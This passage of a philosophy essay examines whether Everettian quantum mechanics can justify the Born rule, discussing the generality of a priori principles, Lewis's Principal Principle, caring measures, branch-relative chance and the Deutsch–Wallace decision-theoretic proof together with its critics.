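In 2002, John Hawthorne defended a more ambitious kind of contingent a priori knowledge that does not come from the way we introduce names. Ordinary inductive reasoning is one way to motivate the idea. Suppose certain evidence would entitle a scientist to accept a theory. It seems that she could work out, before getting the evidence, that if she gets it, the theory is true. She would have reached this conditional by thought alone, yet it is false in some possible worlds, where the evidence is misleading. In *Contingent A Priori Knowledge*, Turri argues that people can even know such things a priori while recognizing that they are contingent.

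If Hawthorne and Turri are right, nobody should reject the amplitude principle just because it is contingent. Their view would be a serious problem for a generality requirement that a priori principles be true in every world, but much less of a problem for a requirement about the principles' content. The scientist's conditional mentions a particular theory and particular evidence, but she arrives at it by applying general standards of good explanation, so it isn't a basic principle.

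### What if there are no general rules?

The generality requirement would have a different problem if there were no general principles of the relevant kind. Norton holds that there are no universal rules of inference outside deductive logic, and that contingent facts warrant each inductive inference within a limited domain. Someone who has melted a few samples of bismuth at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because samples of one chemical element generally agree in such properties. The same reasoning would fail for wax, because different kinds of wax have different melting points. In *What Powers Inductive Inference?*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton maintains that nobody has stated a general schema, such as "some As are B, therefore all As are B", that has no exceptions.

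If Norton is right, there are no basic principles of inductive reasoning, so the amplitude principle can't be faulted for being less general than other such principles. Adlam and Barandes can accommodate this, since they say only what such principles would be like insofar as one believes in them. Norton's view doesn't support a primitive amplitude principle either. He holds that facts warrant all our inductive inferences, and this rules out a rule about credences that holds a priori, with no facts to warrant it. The premise that basic principles are more general would have nothing to apply to, but the conclusion that the amplitude principle is not a basic a priori principle would still stand.

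An Everettian might use Norton's view to argue that the branching of the universe is itself the local fact that warrants credences of 2/3 and 1/3. This would no longer defend an a priori principle. It would also need the branching to make Alice's credences reliable, as the background fact does in the bismuth case. If samples of an element do agree, someone who reasons from one sample to the rest will usually get the melting point right. For Alice, the fact is that "up" and "down" both occur, in branches with certain weights. Whether this makes her credences reliable depends on how much each of her successors counts, and choosing how to count them already determines which credences come out as reliable, as it did when the goal was accuracy.

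Adlam and Barandes recommend that Everettians instead derive the Born rule from something more general. Norton's view does threaten this alternative, because such a derivation has no starting point if there are no universal principles of rational credence.

### What if the possible worlds are the branches?

The discussion so far has assumed that some possible worlds lack amplitudes, but Alastair Wilson defends a theory on which none do. He holds that contingency emerges from the many worlds of quantum mechanics and is not fundamental. Schoonen (2024), in *What Everett Couldn't Know*, quotes Wilson's central thesis, that to be a metaphysically possible world "is to be an Everett world". On this view, saying that a coin might have landed heads means that it, or something very like it, lands heads in another Everett world. Whatever is physically impossible is then impossible without qualification,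 so there are no Newtonian worlds.

This contradicts the argument's claim that most possible worlds have no branching wave function. Adlam and Barandes foresee the difficulty, since they say they are using "the usual philosophical notion of possible worlds". But Wilson's view also creates difficulties for the principle it might seem to rescue. In *The Nature of Contingency* (2020), Wilson treats the whole multiverse as a collection of possible worlds rather than as one. The worlds run in parallel and never split, so a principle that begins "if your world has a branching wave function" would have to be about the collection instead. Wilson also analyzes objective chance in terms of the quantum weights of sets of worlds, which makes the link between weight and credence an instance of the general link between chance and credence.

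Even if Newtonian worlds are impossible in Wilson's sense, the generality requirement still applies, because nobody can rule out Newtonian physics by thought alone. People in the eighteenth century had good reasons to believe it, and it took experiments to show that they were wrong. A person reasoning a priori has to allow for every such hypothesis, including any that turn out to describe no possible world. The requirement can therefore be about hypotheses instead of worlds, so that basic principles of belief should let a person assess many different theories without singling out the contents of one. Wilson's theory doesn't undermine this version, since the theory itself relies on the evidence for quantum mechanics.

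### Should philosophy overrule physics?

Wallace objects to testing the many-worlds interpretation against a priori philosophy. He accepts that doing so is logically coherent, since anyone who is sure of a philosophical claim must reject a theory that contradicts it. But he points out that we do not usually treat science this way. If a philosopher's account of the passage of time conflicted with special relativity, most people would give up the account and keep relativity. Wallace names Adlam among the critics who concede that unmodified quantum mechanics more or less is the many-worlds interpretation and then reject it on philosophical grounds. He suggests that these critics place too much confidence in analytic philosophy.

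The complaint has some force against the larger project of Adlam and Barandes, who conclude that the many-worlds interpretation cannot account for its own evidence. It has less force against the generality requirement, which counts only against one account of why people in a branching universe should expect what the Born rule predicts, not against the existence of many worlds. That account is also a priori epistemology, so anyone who distrusts a priori epistemology should distrust the amplitude principle too. Wallace does not ask anyone to accept the amplitude principle as primitive. He suggests that in a quantum universe we may be able to derive the link between objective probability and credence from weaker assumptions than usual.

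The comparison with relativity is also imperfect, because physicists could confirm relativity without first deciding whether time really passes. Much of the evidence for quantum mechanics consists of frequencies that agree with the Born rule, and these frequencies support the many-worlds interpretation only if people in a many-worlds universe should expect them. Wallace would answer that the Born rule is part of the successful theory, and that the theory, taken literally, describes many worlds. But this leaves open what justifies an Everettian in using the rule when every result occurs.

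Wallace's complaint most weakens the claim that the generality requirement "seems natural". Philosophers formed their sense of what a basic principle of belief looks like when almost everybody assumed that a measurement has one result. Wallace notes that uncertainty about one's own location in the universe hardly arises in pre-quantum physics but is everywhere in a branching universe. Intuitions developed for the first situation may be a poor guide to the second, so it would be unwise to reject the amplitude principle just because it looks odd. However, the problem of the rival rules does not depend on such intuitions. Someone who already believes that the universe branches, and is not committed to older ideas about rationality, still needs a reason to choose k = 1 over k = 2.

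## Is the principle that ties belief to chance any better off?

A defender who cannot say why credences should follow squared moduli may reply that nobody can say why credences should follow chances either. Few people reject the physics of radioactive decay for that reason. If a rule about chance can be basic, perhaps a rule about branch weight can be too.

### The Principal Principle

David Lewis stated the standard rule about chance in 1980 and called it the Principal Principle. Let C stand for the credences of a reasonable person who has no evidence yet. Then

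C(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x.

Here A is any claim about what happens, the vertical bar means "on the supposition that", and E is any further admissible evidence. Roughly, evidence is admissible if it bears on A only by bearing on the chance of A. For example, Wallace mentions a neutron with a 50% chance of decaying in the next 608 seconds. Someone who knows this chance should have a credence of 1/2 that the neutron will decay in that time, and learning which laboratory it came from shouldn't change that credence. A reliable message from the future about whether the neutron decayed would be inadmissible, because it would bear directly on the decay and not only on its chance.

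The principle also applies to people who don't know the chance. If Alice is three-quarters confident that a coin is fair and one-quarter confident that its chance of landing heads is 0.9, her credence in heads should be (3/4)(0.5) + (1/4)(0.9) = 0.6.

Like the conditional version of the amplitude principle, this rule tells people what to believe if the world has a certain feature, in this case chance, which many possible worlds may lack. Brown and Ben Porath (2020), in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, note that Lewis did not believe in chances in a deterministic universe. If he was right, the Principal Principle applies to nothing in a Newtonian world, except perhaps trivial chances of 0 and 1. If no basic principle may mention a feature that most worlds lack, then the Principal Principle isn't basic either.

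Adlam and Barandes could answer that chance isn't a kind of ontology. Particles, fields and collapsing wave functions might all have chances, whereas only wave functions have amplitudes. That difference is real, but we can recognize chances in such different worlds only if we have an idea of chance that doesn't depend on what the world is made of. Perhaps we recognize chance by what it does, especially by how it affects what we should believe.

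### Lewis's intensities and Papineau's reply

Lewis discussed the corresponding quantum rule in "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", a lecture he gave in Canberra in 2001. He called branch weights "intensities". According to Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, Lewis regarded the rule that we should match our expectations to intensities as an addition to the familiar rule about chances. Lewis complained that believers in many worlds cannot use the old rule to justify the new one, because intensities are too unlike chances. We normally think that only one of the results that have chances will happen, whereas all the results with intensities happen.

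Papineau finds this complaint puzzling. An Everettian replaces the chance rule with the intensity rule, and so doesn't need to derive one from the other. The intensity rule lacks a justification in the same way the chance rule always did.

Papineau had argued for this parity at more length in 1996 in *Many Minds are No Worse than One*, which defends a version of Everett's view on which both the measuring device and the observer's mind divide at each measurement. According to Papineau, when we treat a number as a probability, we estimate it from observed frequencies and use it to weigh the possible results of our actions. He argues that neither practice has a generally accepted justification, even if there is only one world.

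If each of Alice's 900 atoms has a 2/3 chance of giving "up", the law of large numbers makes it very probable that the frequency will be close to 2/3. The probability of between 558 and 642 readings of "up" is about 99.7%. But to estimate the chance, Alice needs to reason in the other direction, from 600 readings of "up" to a chance of about 2/3, and statisticians of different schools still disagree about what justifies that step. The law is also stated in terms of probability, so it can't explain why probabilities deserve attention. An Everettian can do the same calculation and conclude that the branches with between 558 and 642 readings of "up" have a total weight of about 99.7%.

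Using probabilities to make decisions is no easier to justify. People want good results, and a result that was very probable but didn't happen is of no use to them. Why should they choose the action that makes a good result probable? Papineau reports that many philosophers now take it as a primitive fact that they should.

The rival rules from earlier make his point more concrete. Suppose there is only one world, and Bob accepts that each atom has a 2/3 chance of giving "up". He squares the chances and rescales them to get a credence of 4/5, so he pays 80 cents for each ticket that is worth a dollar if the reading is "up". We warn him that over 900 atoms he will very probably lose about $120. Bob replies that he doesn't measure what to expect by chances. If he squares and rescales the chances of whole sequences of readings, nearly all of the total belongs to sequences with about 720 readings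 of "up", in which he breaks even. He is as hard to refute here as in the many-worlds case, because we would have to assume that chance, and not its rescaled square, should guide him.

This weakens the objection that a sceptic could refuse to adopt the amplitude principle. It also affects Adlam and Barandes's claim that symmetries should guide credences only when a process selects the outcome. They justify relying on symmetries in that case by saying that doing so will lead to accurate predictions "with high probability", which is a reason only for someone who already lets high probabilities guide her.

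The obvious reply to Papineau is that chance, unlike weight, at least measures a result's prospects of being the one that happens. Papineau grants the contrast but calls it a "dangler", an assumption that plays no part in either of the two practices. He may be right about the practices, but he shows only that the two rules are equally unjustified, and a person could respond by doubting chance more instead of doubting weight less. His argument also doesn't directly address the generality requirement, which concerns what a basic principle may mention, not whether anyone can argue for it.

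The parity also depends on whether the intensity rule gives the same advice as the chance rule. The philosopher Peter J. Lewis imagined an invitation to join Schrödinger's cat in a box that has a 50% chance of filling with poison, with some punishment for refusing. If the intensity rule tells you to consider only what your successors will experience, you should get in, because your only successor will come out unharmed. David Lewis similarly argued that an Everettian should never expect death. He took this as a reason to wish the theory false, but not to believe it false.

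Papineau answers that an Everettian need not ignore branches in which she has no successor. At the time of the decision, the branches in which she dies have half the weight, and she can care about them as people ordinarily care about what happens after their deaths. His example is someone who wants a secret garden to flourish even though nobody will ever see it again. On this version of the rule, she should stay out of the box, which agrees with ordinary thinking about chance.

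### Caring about one's successors

Adlam and Barandes imagine someone who defends a primitive amplitude principle, and Greaves (2003) defends a similar position in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. Greaves argues that an Everettian can accept the Born rule as "something of a *primitive*", but as a rule about how much to care, not about what to believe.

In Greaves's view, Alice has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement, but she still lacks a way to weigh her successors' interests against each other. Greaves proposes that a rational Everettian cares about her successors in proportion to the weights of their branches, and calls these degrees of concern a caring measure.

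In one of her examples, you may sign a form before a measurement. If you sign, the successor who sees "up" has to eat olives, which you hate, and the successor who sees "down" gets chocolate. If you don't sign, nobody eats anything. Suppose that olives are as bad as chocolate is good, so that their values are −1 and +1. With weights of 2/3 for "up" and 1/3 for "down", signing is worth

(2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(+1) = −1/3,

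so you should not sign. Someone who cared equally about both successors would be indifferent. The calculation has the same form as an ordinary one about a risky choice, but both of its terms describe things that will actually happen.

This may be why Papineau (2004) claims, in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, that Everettian metaphysics accounts for probability "rather better than orthodox metaphysics does". In a single world, a sensible gambler can aim at the best expected result and still lose everything. An Everettian who wants the best total over her successors, counted by weight, is certain to get whatever total her choice produces. This removes the gap between what she aims at and what she gets, but only if she already wants to count her successors by weight.

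Greaves defends taking the rule as primitive by comparing it with self-interest. Many philosophers hold that being the same person over time consists only of certain relations of memory, character and causation between earlier and later stages of a life. One might then ask why I should care especially about a future person who bears these relations to me. Greaves answers that this is what self-interest always was, whether or not we realized it. If pressed further, she can offer only the evolutionary explanation that creatures that did not look after their futures died out. Similarly, she says, caring in proportion to weight is what rationality always was, and creatures that ignored weight died out in the branches with high weight.

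As Greaves recognizes, the evolutionary part of this comparison cannot persuade anyone who doubts that weight matters, because reckless creatures also flourish in some branches, and the explanation discounts those branches for their low weight. The comparison is also weak because it is easier to see why someone might take a special interest in a future person who will remember her life and carry out her plans than in one whose branch has a large squared modulus. Greaves suggests that we might say there is "more of" a successor with a higher weight, so that more of one's future lies in that branch. Understanding weight as an amount of future would make it easier to see why it matters, but the word "amount" might only restate the claim that we should care more about successors with higher weight.

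A caring measure would also have to explain why experiments support quantum mechanics. Greaves conjectures that it can, since it fixes the odds at which a rational Everettian bets. She argues that if someone bets both before and after a measurement, and doesn't update her credence in a theory in the standard Bayesian way, a bookmaker can offer her three bets that together lose money in every branch. Greaves admits that this argument has no force against a person who considers the result irrelevant to the theory and keeps her old credence. A more general worry is that caring more about someone is not usually a reason to think that one *is* that person, yet Alice is supposed to learn something from evidence about where she is.

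Greaves defends her rule partly by arguing that the systematic alternatives fail, because small changes in how we divide the wave function into branches would change their recommendations. The more her rule depends on this argument, the less primitive it is. The claim that the rule is "what rationality is" also sounds more like a discovery than something one could know by thought alone.

### Chance as whatever plays a certain role

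Before modern chemistry, people knew water as the clear liquid that falls as rain, fills rivers and relieves thirst. Chemists discovered that H₂O does these things. Nobody could have known a priori that water is H₂O, but a person who understands the word "water" may know a priori, at least roughly, that water is whatever plays this role. Some philosophers treat chance in the same way. They describe a role for it, which includes showing itself in frequencies and guiding credences, and leave it to physics to find out what plays that role. An Everettian can then reason as follows:

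- One's credences should match whatever quantity plays the role of chance.
- In our universe, branch weight plays the role of chance.
- Therefore, one's credences should match branch weights.

Only the first premise needs to be a priori, and it doesn't mention amplitudes. It makes sense in a world of particles, a world of fields, or a world where nothing plays the role of chance. The claim about branch weight comes from physics, so it doesn't matter that it holds in only a few possible worlds. On this account, Adlam and Barandes would be right that no basic a priori principle mentions amplitudes, but an Everettian wouldn't need one that does.

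Wallace makes the identification that this argument requires. Philosophers have proposed that objective probabilities are relative frequencies, parts of the best summary of the facts, expressions of symmetries, or new basic ingredients of the world. Wallace argues that if quantum mechanics is correct, then once decoherence has taken place, these either are squared moduli or depend entirely on them. Decoherence is essential because squared moduli do not behave like probabilities while the components still interfere, as Franklin points out in *A Challenge for Humean Everettians* (2024).

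A principle for branch weights can also have nearly the same form as Lewis's. In *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* (2002), Wallace formulated an "Everett Principal Principle", under which a person's credence in A given E should be the weight of the branches with both A and E, divided by the weight of those with E. Suppose Alice has measured two atoms but has not seen the readings, and learns that at least one was "up". The four pairs of readings have weights of 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and she can rule out only the last, in which neither reading is "up". Her credence that the first reading was "up" should therefore be (6/9)/(8/9) = 3/4.

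Wallace adds that an Everettian needs no clause about inadmissible evidence. Before a measurement there is no fact about which single result will occur, so not even a time traveler could reveal one.

### Does branch weight earn the name?

In "Humean Supervenience Debugged" (1994), Lewis argued that philosophers may posit whatever features of reality they like, but should not call one of them "chance" until they have shown that knowing about it could constrain rational credence. He was criticizing people who treat chance as a basic property of physical systems, but his demand applies equally to branch weight.

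The principle that ties belief to chance creates a difficulty for the comparison with water. A chemist who knew everything about H₂O molecules could work out that large numbers of them form a clear liquid at room temperature. The corresponding descriptive facts about branch weight are undisputed. It obeys the axioms of probability, and almost all of it belongs to branches whose long-run frequencies are close to the Born rule's. But the role of chance is partly normative, because credences *ought* to follow chance. If we include this norm in the role, credences should by definition follow whatever plays it, but whether branch weight plays it is no longer purely a matter of physics. If we leave the norm out, physicists may be able to establish that weight plays the role, but we still have to explain why credences should follow whatever does.

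The rival rules make this difficulty worse, since each fits the frequencies in the branches that it counts most heavily. If one hypothesis gives an atom a 2/3 chance of "up" and another gives it 4/5, they describe different possible worlds, and Alice's 600 readings are evidence about which is actual. By contrast, the rival rules for weighting branches all describe the same universe. Papineau would say that an Everettian may stipulate that frequencies are evidence for weights, as everybody else does for chances. But that stipulation would give branch weight this role without showing that anyone had discovered that it has it.

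Adlam rejected the parity between the two rules in 2014 for a related reason. She takes the link to credence to be part of what chance means, so an ordinary probabilistic theory includes that link from the start. Something in the world must satisfy the Principal Principle and make credences that follow the principle tend to be true, but the theory doesn't have to specify what it is. Adlam calls the probabilities in such theories "placeholders", and holds that a theory containing them may be incomplete but is not incoherent. Everettians can't use a placeholder, because they have already stated everything that exists. They have to show that the wave function meets both conditions.

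This seems right as a description of the two kinds of theory, but whether it favors ordinary chance depends on how much a theory may take for granted. Lewis's demand rules out placeholders too, since a physicist who posits "something that ought to guide credence" has not shown that anything could. Anyone who accepts that demand should agree with Papineau that ordinary chance is no better off, unless some account of chance meets it. Adlam's more permissive standard lets ordinary theories have their probabilities for free and makes Everettians work for theirs. An Everettian may find that unfair, since a theory that names its candidate takes a risk that a theory with a placeholder avoids. But saying what plays a role is an advantage only if the candidate really plays it. (Everettians could try to add the missing link as a further law, but that would be a different theory or at least a different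 defense.)

Some Everettians, including Wallace, hope to prove that rational people must let branch weight guide their credences. In a passage that Brown and Ben Porath quote, Wallace says that an Everettian derivation of the Principal Principle would solve a problem that "could not be solved" if the universe did not branch. Tappenden (2019), in *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate*, likewise suggests that we can reinterpret some supposed derivations of the Born rule as justifications of a simplified Principal Principle. Reinterpreted this way, the arguments assume that objective probability is relative branch weight and show why subjective probabilities should match it.

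If a proof of this kind succeeds, we will have a stronger case for calling branch weight "chance" than most accounts of chance have made for their own candidates. The functional reading cannot replace the proof, because without the proof we have no reason to think that branch weight plays the normative part of chance's role.

### Chances within a single branch

Lewis thought he could meet his own demand because he took facts about chance to be facts about ordinary events. On his view, chances are the probabilities in the summary of a world's whole history that best combines simplicity, information and fit with what happens. This connects chances closely to frequencies, which people already use to form expectations. In 2022, Isaac Wilhelm applied the same idea to each Everettian branch separately. Franklin's paper is a reply to Wilhelm.

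Wilhelm treats branches as complete histories that extend infinitely into the past and future. Two branches may be exact duplicates for a long time, and a "split" is the point at which they begin to differ. The chances for the people in a branch come from the best summary of that branch, so they fit the Born rule if the branch's frequencies do. In what Everettians call a "maverick" branch, the frequencies are very different from those the Born rule gives. The chances there are generally different too, and Wilhelm thinks the inhabitants should have different expectations. Franklin notes that a slightly unusual branch might still have Born-rule chances, since the squared moduli also have a role in the dynamics and using them could make the summary simpler.

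The proposal does not use decision theory or give weight a direct role in defining chance. But Franklin argues that it breaks the link between chance and credence. Many branches contain exact duplicates of Alice who have recorded the same 900 readings and have the same thoughts. The Born rule will hold in some of these branches for as long as anyone makes measurements, and will fail in others from tomorrow onward. Since chances depend on the whole history of a branch, these duplicates have different chances now. But unless beliefs depend on something besides a person's present physical state, they all have the same credences. Alice could not learn from any evidence which chances are hers, so she cannot follow an instruction to match her credences to them.

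Franklin concludes that the Principal Principle fails on Wilhelm's account. This is too quick, since the principle also applies to people who don't know the chances, as in the example of the coin. Suppose that the chance of "up" on the next atom is 2/3 in some of the branches that fit Alice's evidence and 1/10 in the rest. If q is her credence that she is in a branch of the first sort, her credence in "up" should be

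q(2/3) + (1 − q)(1/10).

This is close to 2/3 if q is close to 1, and only about 0.38 if q is 1/2. The Principal Principle holds for either value.

Wilhelm's chances do nothing to fix q. If there were only one world, Alice might appeal to induction and say that the future will probably resemble the past. Franklin objects that she isn't justified in saying this here, because the theory implies that duplicates of her with very different futures also exist. An Everettian who lets weight guide credence can reply that the branches with regular futures have nearly all the weight, so q should be close to 1. Wilhelm cannot say this without an independent reason to expect high-weight branches, and such a reason would make the branch-relative chances unnecessary.

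Franklin traces the problem to two quantities that usually match. One is the frequencies along a branch, which people observe and theories of chance like Lewis's summarize. The other is the spread of possible futures across branches, which someone faces when she makes a decision. In a single world, we estimate the possibilities from the frequencies and have no reason to distinguish them. In many worlds, the two must differ in some branches. Franklin thinks that even an observer with a maverick history should bet according to the Born rule, since the possible outcomes of her next measurement have the usual weights. For this last step, he relies on other philosophers' arguments from decision theory and symmetry rather than giving his own. Franklin concludes that even if we accept Wilhelm's chances, we still need something like the decision-theoretic arguments to work out what credences to have.

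## Can general principles of rational choice yield the Born rule?

In 1999, Deutsch set out to prove, without assuming anything about probability, that a rational person who believes in many worlds must bet as if the Born rule gave the probabilities. Wallace has since rebuilt the proof several times, most fully in his book *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012). If the proof succeeds, the amplitude principle follows from norms of rational choice and facts about the wave function, and nobody has to accept it as primitive. But the norms have to be general, or the proof only moves the original difficulty into its premises.

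Wallace (2002), in *Everettian Rationality*, divides the quantitative problem in two: why we should use probabilities at all, and why they should be squared moduli. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has a standard explanation of why we use probabilities. If someone's preferences meet certain conditions, she acts as if she had given each result a probability and then chosen whatever has the best expected value. Her probability for a result is roughly the price she would pay for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the result occurs. Normally, two people can meet all the conditions and still disagree about every price. Deutsch claims that in a branching universe only one set of prices is rational. (There, a ticket pays a dollar to each successor who gets the result, so it can have a price even if Alice is not uncertain about anything.)

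### From equal amplitudes to two-thirds

Suppose that Alice's atom has an amplitude of √(1/2) for each result, and that she cares only about money. She can have a ticket that pays a dollar in the "up" branch or one that pays a dollar in the "down" branch. With the "up" ticket, the measurement leads to

√(1/2) (up, paid) + √(1/2) (down, unpaid),

and with the "down" ticket it leads to

√(1/2) (up, unpaid) + √(1/2) (down, paid).

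Now suppose that in both cases she gets rid of the atom and every trace of the reading after the payment. Either ticket then leads to

√(1/2) (paid) + √(1/2) (unpaid).

The two choices produce the same physical state, so she has no reason to prefer either. She never cared about the reading, so erasing its traces makes no difference to her, and she should value the original tickets equally too. The two tickets together pay a dollar in every branch, so each is worth 50 cents. Wallace agrees with Deutsch that this step is pivotal, because it is the first to connect amplitudes with probabilities.

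The argument fails if the amplitudes are √(2/3) and √(1/3). The "up" ticket then leads to √(2/3) (paid) + √(1/3) (unpaid), while the "down" ticket leads to √(1/3) (paid) + √(2/3) (unpaid). These are different states, and Alice may prefer one of them.

She can get around this by dividing the larger component. In the "up" branch, she sends a photon through a device that gives it equal amplitudes for going left and going right. Each part then has an amplitude of √(2/3) × √(1/2) = √(1/3), so the whole state is

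√(1/3) (up, left) + √(1/3) (up, right) + √(1/3) (down).

There are now three equal amplitudes, and the earlier argument applies to any two of them, so a ticket that pays in just one branch is worth the same whichever branch it is. Three such tickets, one for each branch, guarantee a dollar, so each is worth a third of a dollar. The "up" ticket pays in two of the branches, so it is worth two-thirds of a dollar. The photon doesn't change what anybody wins, so Alice shouldn't care whether she sends it. The "up" ticket is therefore worth two-thirds of a dollar without the photon too, which is the price the Born rule gives.

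The weights are squared moduli because the deterministic law keeps the total of the squared moduli constant. When a component divides into two equal parts, each part's amplitude is therefore smaller by a factor of √2, not 2. The same method works for any weight that is a ratio of whole numbers. If the weight of "up" is 1/√2, or about 0.7071, no division into a finite number of equal parts gives exactly that weight, but the ticket must be worth at least as much as one on a weight of 0.70 and no more than one on a weight of 0.71. Closer fractions narrow this range as much as one likes. The phases of the amplitudes don't matter, because a physical operation can change them without affecting anyone's payment.

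The assumption that ticket prices add up is a strong one. Wallace notes that Deutsch's assumptions would make it rational to bet one's mortgage on a one-in-a-million chance of winning Europe's gross national product. They are reasonable only for small sums, and Wallace's later proofs use considerably weaker assumptions.

### The axioms

In Wallace's reconstruction of the 1999 proof, Deutsch makes four assumptions about bets. If a bet pays at least as much as another in every case, one should not rank it lower. One can replace a prize with a bet of equal value. Adding a fixed sum to every payment adds that sum to the bet's value. The banker's side of a bet is worth the negative of the player's side. Wallace calls these assumptions "essentially independent of quantum mechanics".

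A fifth assumption, Physicality, connects the other four to quantum mechanics. Under Physicality, two bets have the same value if a single physical process realizes both. This too looks like a very general norm. For example, a patient who would accept an operation that 90% of people survive should not refuse it because the doctor says instead that 10% die.

However, Wallace's setup hides a further assumption. He gives values to abstract games, each consisting of a quantum state, a quantity to measure and a list of payments. Two laboratories could implement the same game with very different equipment, which might produce very different patterns of branching. Giving the game a single value assumes that Alice doesn't care which laboratory she uses. Wallace's 2012 axioms make it easier to see what would justify this assumption. Four concern what Alice can do, and six concern what she may prefer.

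| Axiom | What it requires | Does it need quantum terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward availability | Alice can bring about any reward in any branch. | No, if one says "situation" instead of "branch" |
| Branching availability | She can divide her branch into parts of any weights without changing anyone's reward. | Yes |
| Erasure | She can remove all traces of how she came to receive a reward. | Only in its formal version, which mentions quantum states |
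| Problem continuity | If she can perform an act, she can also perform any act similar enough to it. | Only to define "similar" |
| Ordering | She can rank any two acts, and her rankings do not go in circles. | No |
| Diachronic consistency | If all her future selves would prefer one next step to another, she now prefers the plan with that step. | No |
| Macrostate indifference | She does not care about microscopic details. | No |
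| Branching indifference | She does not care about branching that leaves everyone's reward unchanged. | Yes |
| State supervenience | Her preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts lead to. | Only in its formal version, which mentions quantum states and unitary acts |
| Solution continuity | If she prefers one act to another, small enough changes to either do not reverse this. | Only to define "small" |

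(A unitary act is one that changes the quantum state in a way the ordinary deterministic law allows.)

Some of the axioms about what Alice can do mention weights, but this is no objection to them, because they describe the world and the generality requirement applies only to norms. Among the norms, ordering, diachronic consistency and macrostate indifference make sense for a gambler in a Newtonian world, who can avoid circular preferences and need not care where each air molecule is. The other three norms need a closer look.

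State supervenience seems to be an instance of a general norm that one should judge acts by what they bring about. A gambler in a Newtonian world could also follow this norm. The formal axiom refers to quantum states only because, if Everettians are right, the quantum state is all there is to an act's outcome. The norm can be disputed, since people sometimes care how an outcome came about, but it is reasonable for someone who only wants money.

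Branching indifference is harder to defend. Alice might like the idea of having two happy successors instead of one, just as some parents want two children. Wallace's main reply is that there is no fact about how many successors she has, just as there is none about the number of branches. The axiom then follows from a fact about decoherence and a general norm that one shouldn't base choices on distinctions that don't exist.

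But Alice might care about variety instead of number. Mandolesi (2018), in *Analysis of Wallace’s Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, mentions the philosopher Adam Elga's "variety rule", on which a superposition of two states can be better than either state alone. For example, Alice might value the lives of a painter and a musician equally but prefer to have one successor of each kind. This difference is real however one describes the branches. Mandolesi points out that Wallace's definition of a reward excludes such preferences, because it requires anyone who is indifferent between two states to be indifferent between either of them and a superposition of both.

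I think the Everettian has a fair answer to this. Ordinary decision theory has a similar restriction, under which someone who values two prizes equally cannot prefer a lottery between them to either prize. Philosophers and economists have argued about that restriction for decades, but it applies to people in any kind of world. Branching indifference is therefore no more specific to quantum mechanics than the facts Wallace uses to apply it.

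Solution continuity is the axiom most likely to be specific to quantum mechanics. The principle that small changes shouldn't reverse a clear preference is general, but Wallace measures the size of a change by amplitude. Adding or removing a component with a weight of 10⁻¹² changes the state very little by this measure. Someone who cares equally about all her successors would not consider that change small, because the person who lives in that component matters to her as much as any other successor.

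### Mandolesi's analysis of the concepts

Mandolesi finds Wallace's proof mostly correct as mathematics, after some repairs, but denies that its axioms are requirements of rationality. One objection is that Wallace uses "reward" in two senses. To show that Alice can always bring about any reward, Wallace says that "envelopes of cash can always be given to people". Elsewhere, a reward has to include everything that affects Alice's preferences, and it is much less obvious that she can always arrange that. Similarly, an act in Wallace's formalism describes what happens to everything in the system and its surroundings. If a friend falls ill under one act but not another, Alice may have a reason to choose between them that has nothing to do with the bets.

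One could answer these complaints by restricting the proof to people who care only about money, and to acts with the same side effects. This would make the theorem less impressive, but people who want other things would presumably still need some reason to use different probabilities.

Small branches are a more serious problem. A wave function that starts out confined to one region immediately develops a thin tail that extends everywhere. Mandolesi concludes that a typical state has some component in every macrostate (every possible large-scale arrangement). Physicists normally ignore the tail as too improbable to matter, but an Everettian can't call it improbable before deriving the Born rule. Strictly speaking, Alice can't even give all her successors a dollar, because in some tiny component the dollar fails to arrive. For the same reason, the proof's assumption that branches never merge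 may be only approximately true.

### Does the past matter?

Jansson, in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*, argues that Wallace can't justify the state supervenience axiom without assuming something about probability. Physicalism, the view that everything about a person depends on physical facts, doesn't imply the axiom, because it implies only that Alice's preferences depend on her physical state when she has them, before she acts. State supervenience concerns the states that her acts would lead to. Two different starting points can lead to the same final state, and physicalism allows Alice to have different preferences at each.

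Determinism only ensures that each act has a definite outcome, so Wallace needs the further claim that a rational Everettian cares only about final states. Jansson quotes two of his defences of this claim. The simpler one is that Alice will spend her winnings only after all the bets are over, so what happens in between shouldn't matter to her. Wallace prefers to say that caring only about the final state is like being indifferent to branching, but over time. He argues that there is no real branching structure below a certain scale, so the details of branching can matter only through their large-scale consequences.

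Jansson's main objection applies even if we grant this. Suppose Cyra has seen a coin land heads 900 times in 1,000 flips, always from the same set-up, and bets on heads. If she had seen only 100 heads, she would have bet on tails. The chance of heads depends only on the set-up, which is the same in both cases, and Cyra knows this. But it is still rational for her to bet differently, because she doesn't know the chance and has different evidence about it in each case.

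The Everettian counterpart is Everley, who knows the quantum state and cares only about rewards. She has measured 1,000 atoms with equal amplitudes for "plus" and "minus", and got "plus" 900 times. She therefore prefers a bet on "plus", but would have preferred one on "minus" if she had got that result 900 times. If she erases her records after the bet, the same bet leads to the same final state whichever record she started with, so under state supervenience her preference should have been the same too. Jansson argues that we can't call Everley irrational for letting her record influence how she weighs the rewards, unless we already assume that she should weigh them by squared moduli.

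One might reply that someone who is sure a coin is fair should have a credence of 1/2 in heads even after a long run of heads. Jansson agrees, but points out that such a person already knows the chance. Everley knows the branch weights, but Wallace is still trying to prove that those weights are chances.

The comparison with Cyra is weaker than it looks. Cyra's flips are evidence about a fact she doesn't know about her coin, whereas Everley already knows all the physical facts. Some branch contains an Everley with 900 readings of "plus" whatever the right way to weigh her successors is, so it is hard to see how she could learn the right way from this record. However, Jansson needs only to show that Wallace's axioms do not rule out Everley's preferences independently of probability. The general norm of judging acts by their outcomes doesn't rule them out, because Everley can accept that norm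 and still weigh the parts of an outcome differently in different circumstances. Wallace also needs the norm that people who agree on all the facts should weigh the same outcome in the same way, whatever they have seen. That norm is also general, and I find it plausible, but it is an additional premise.

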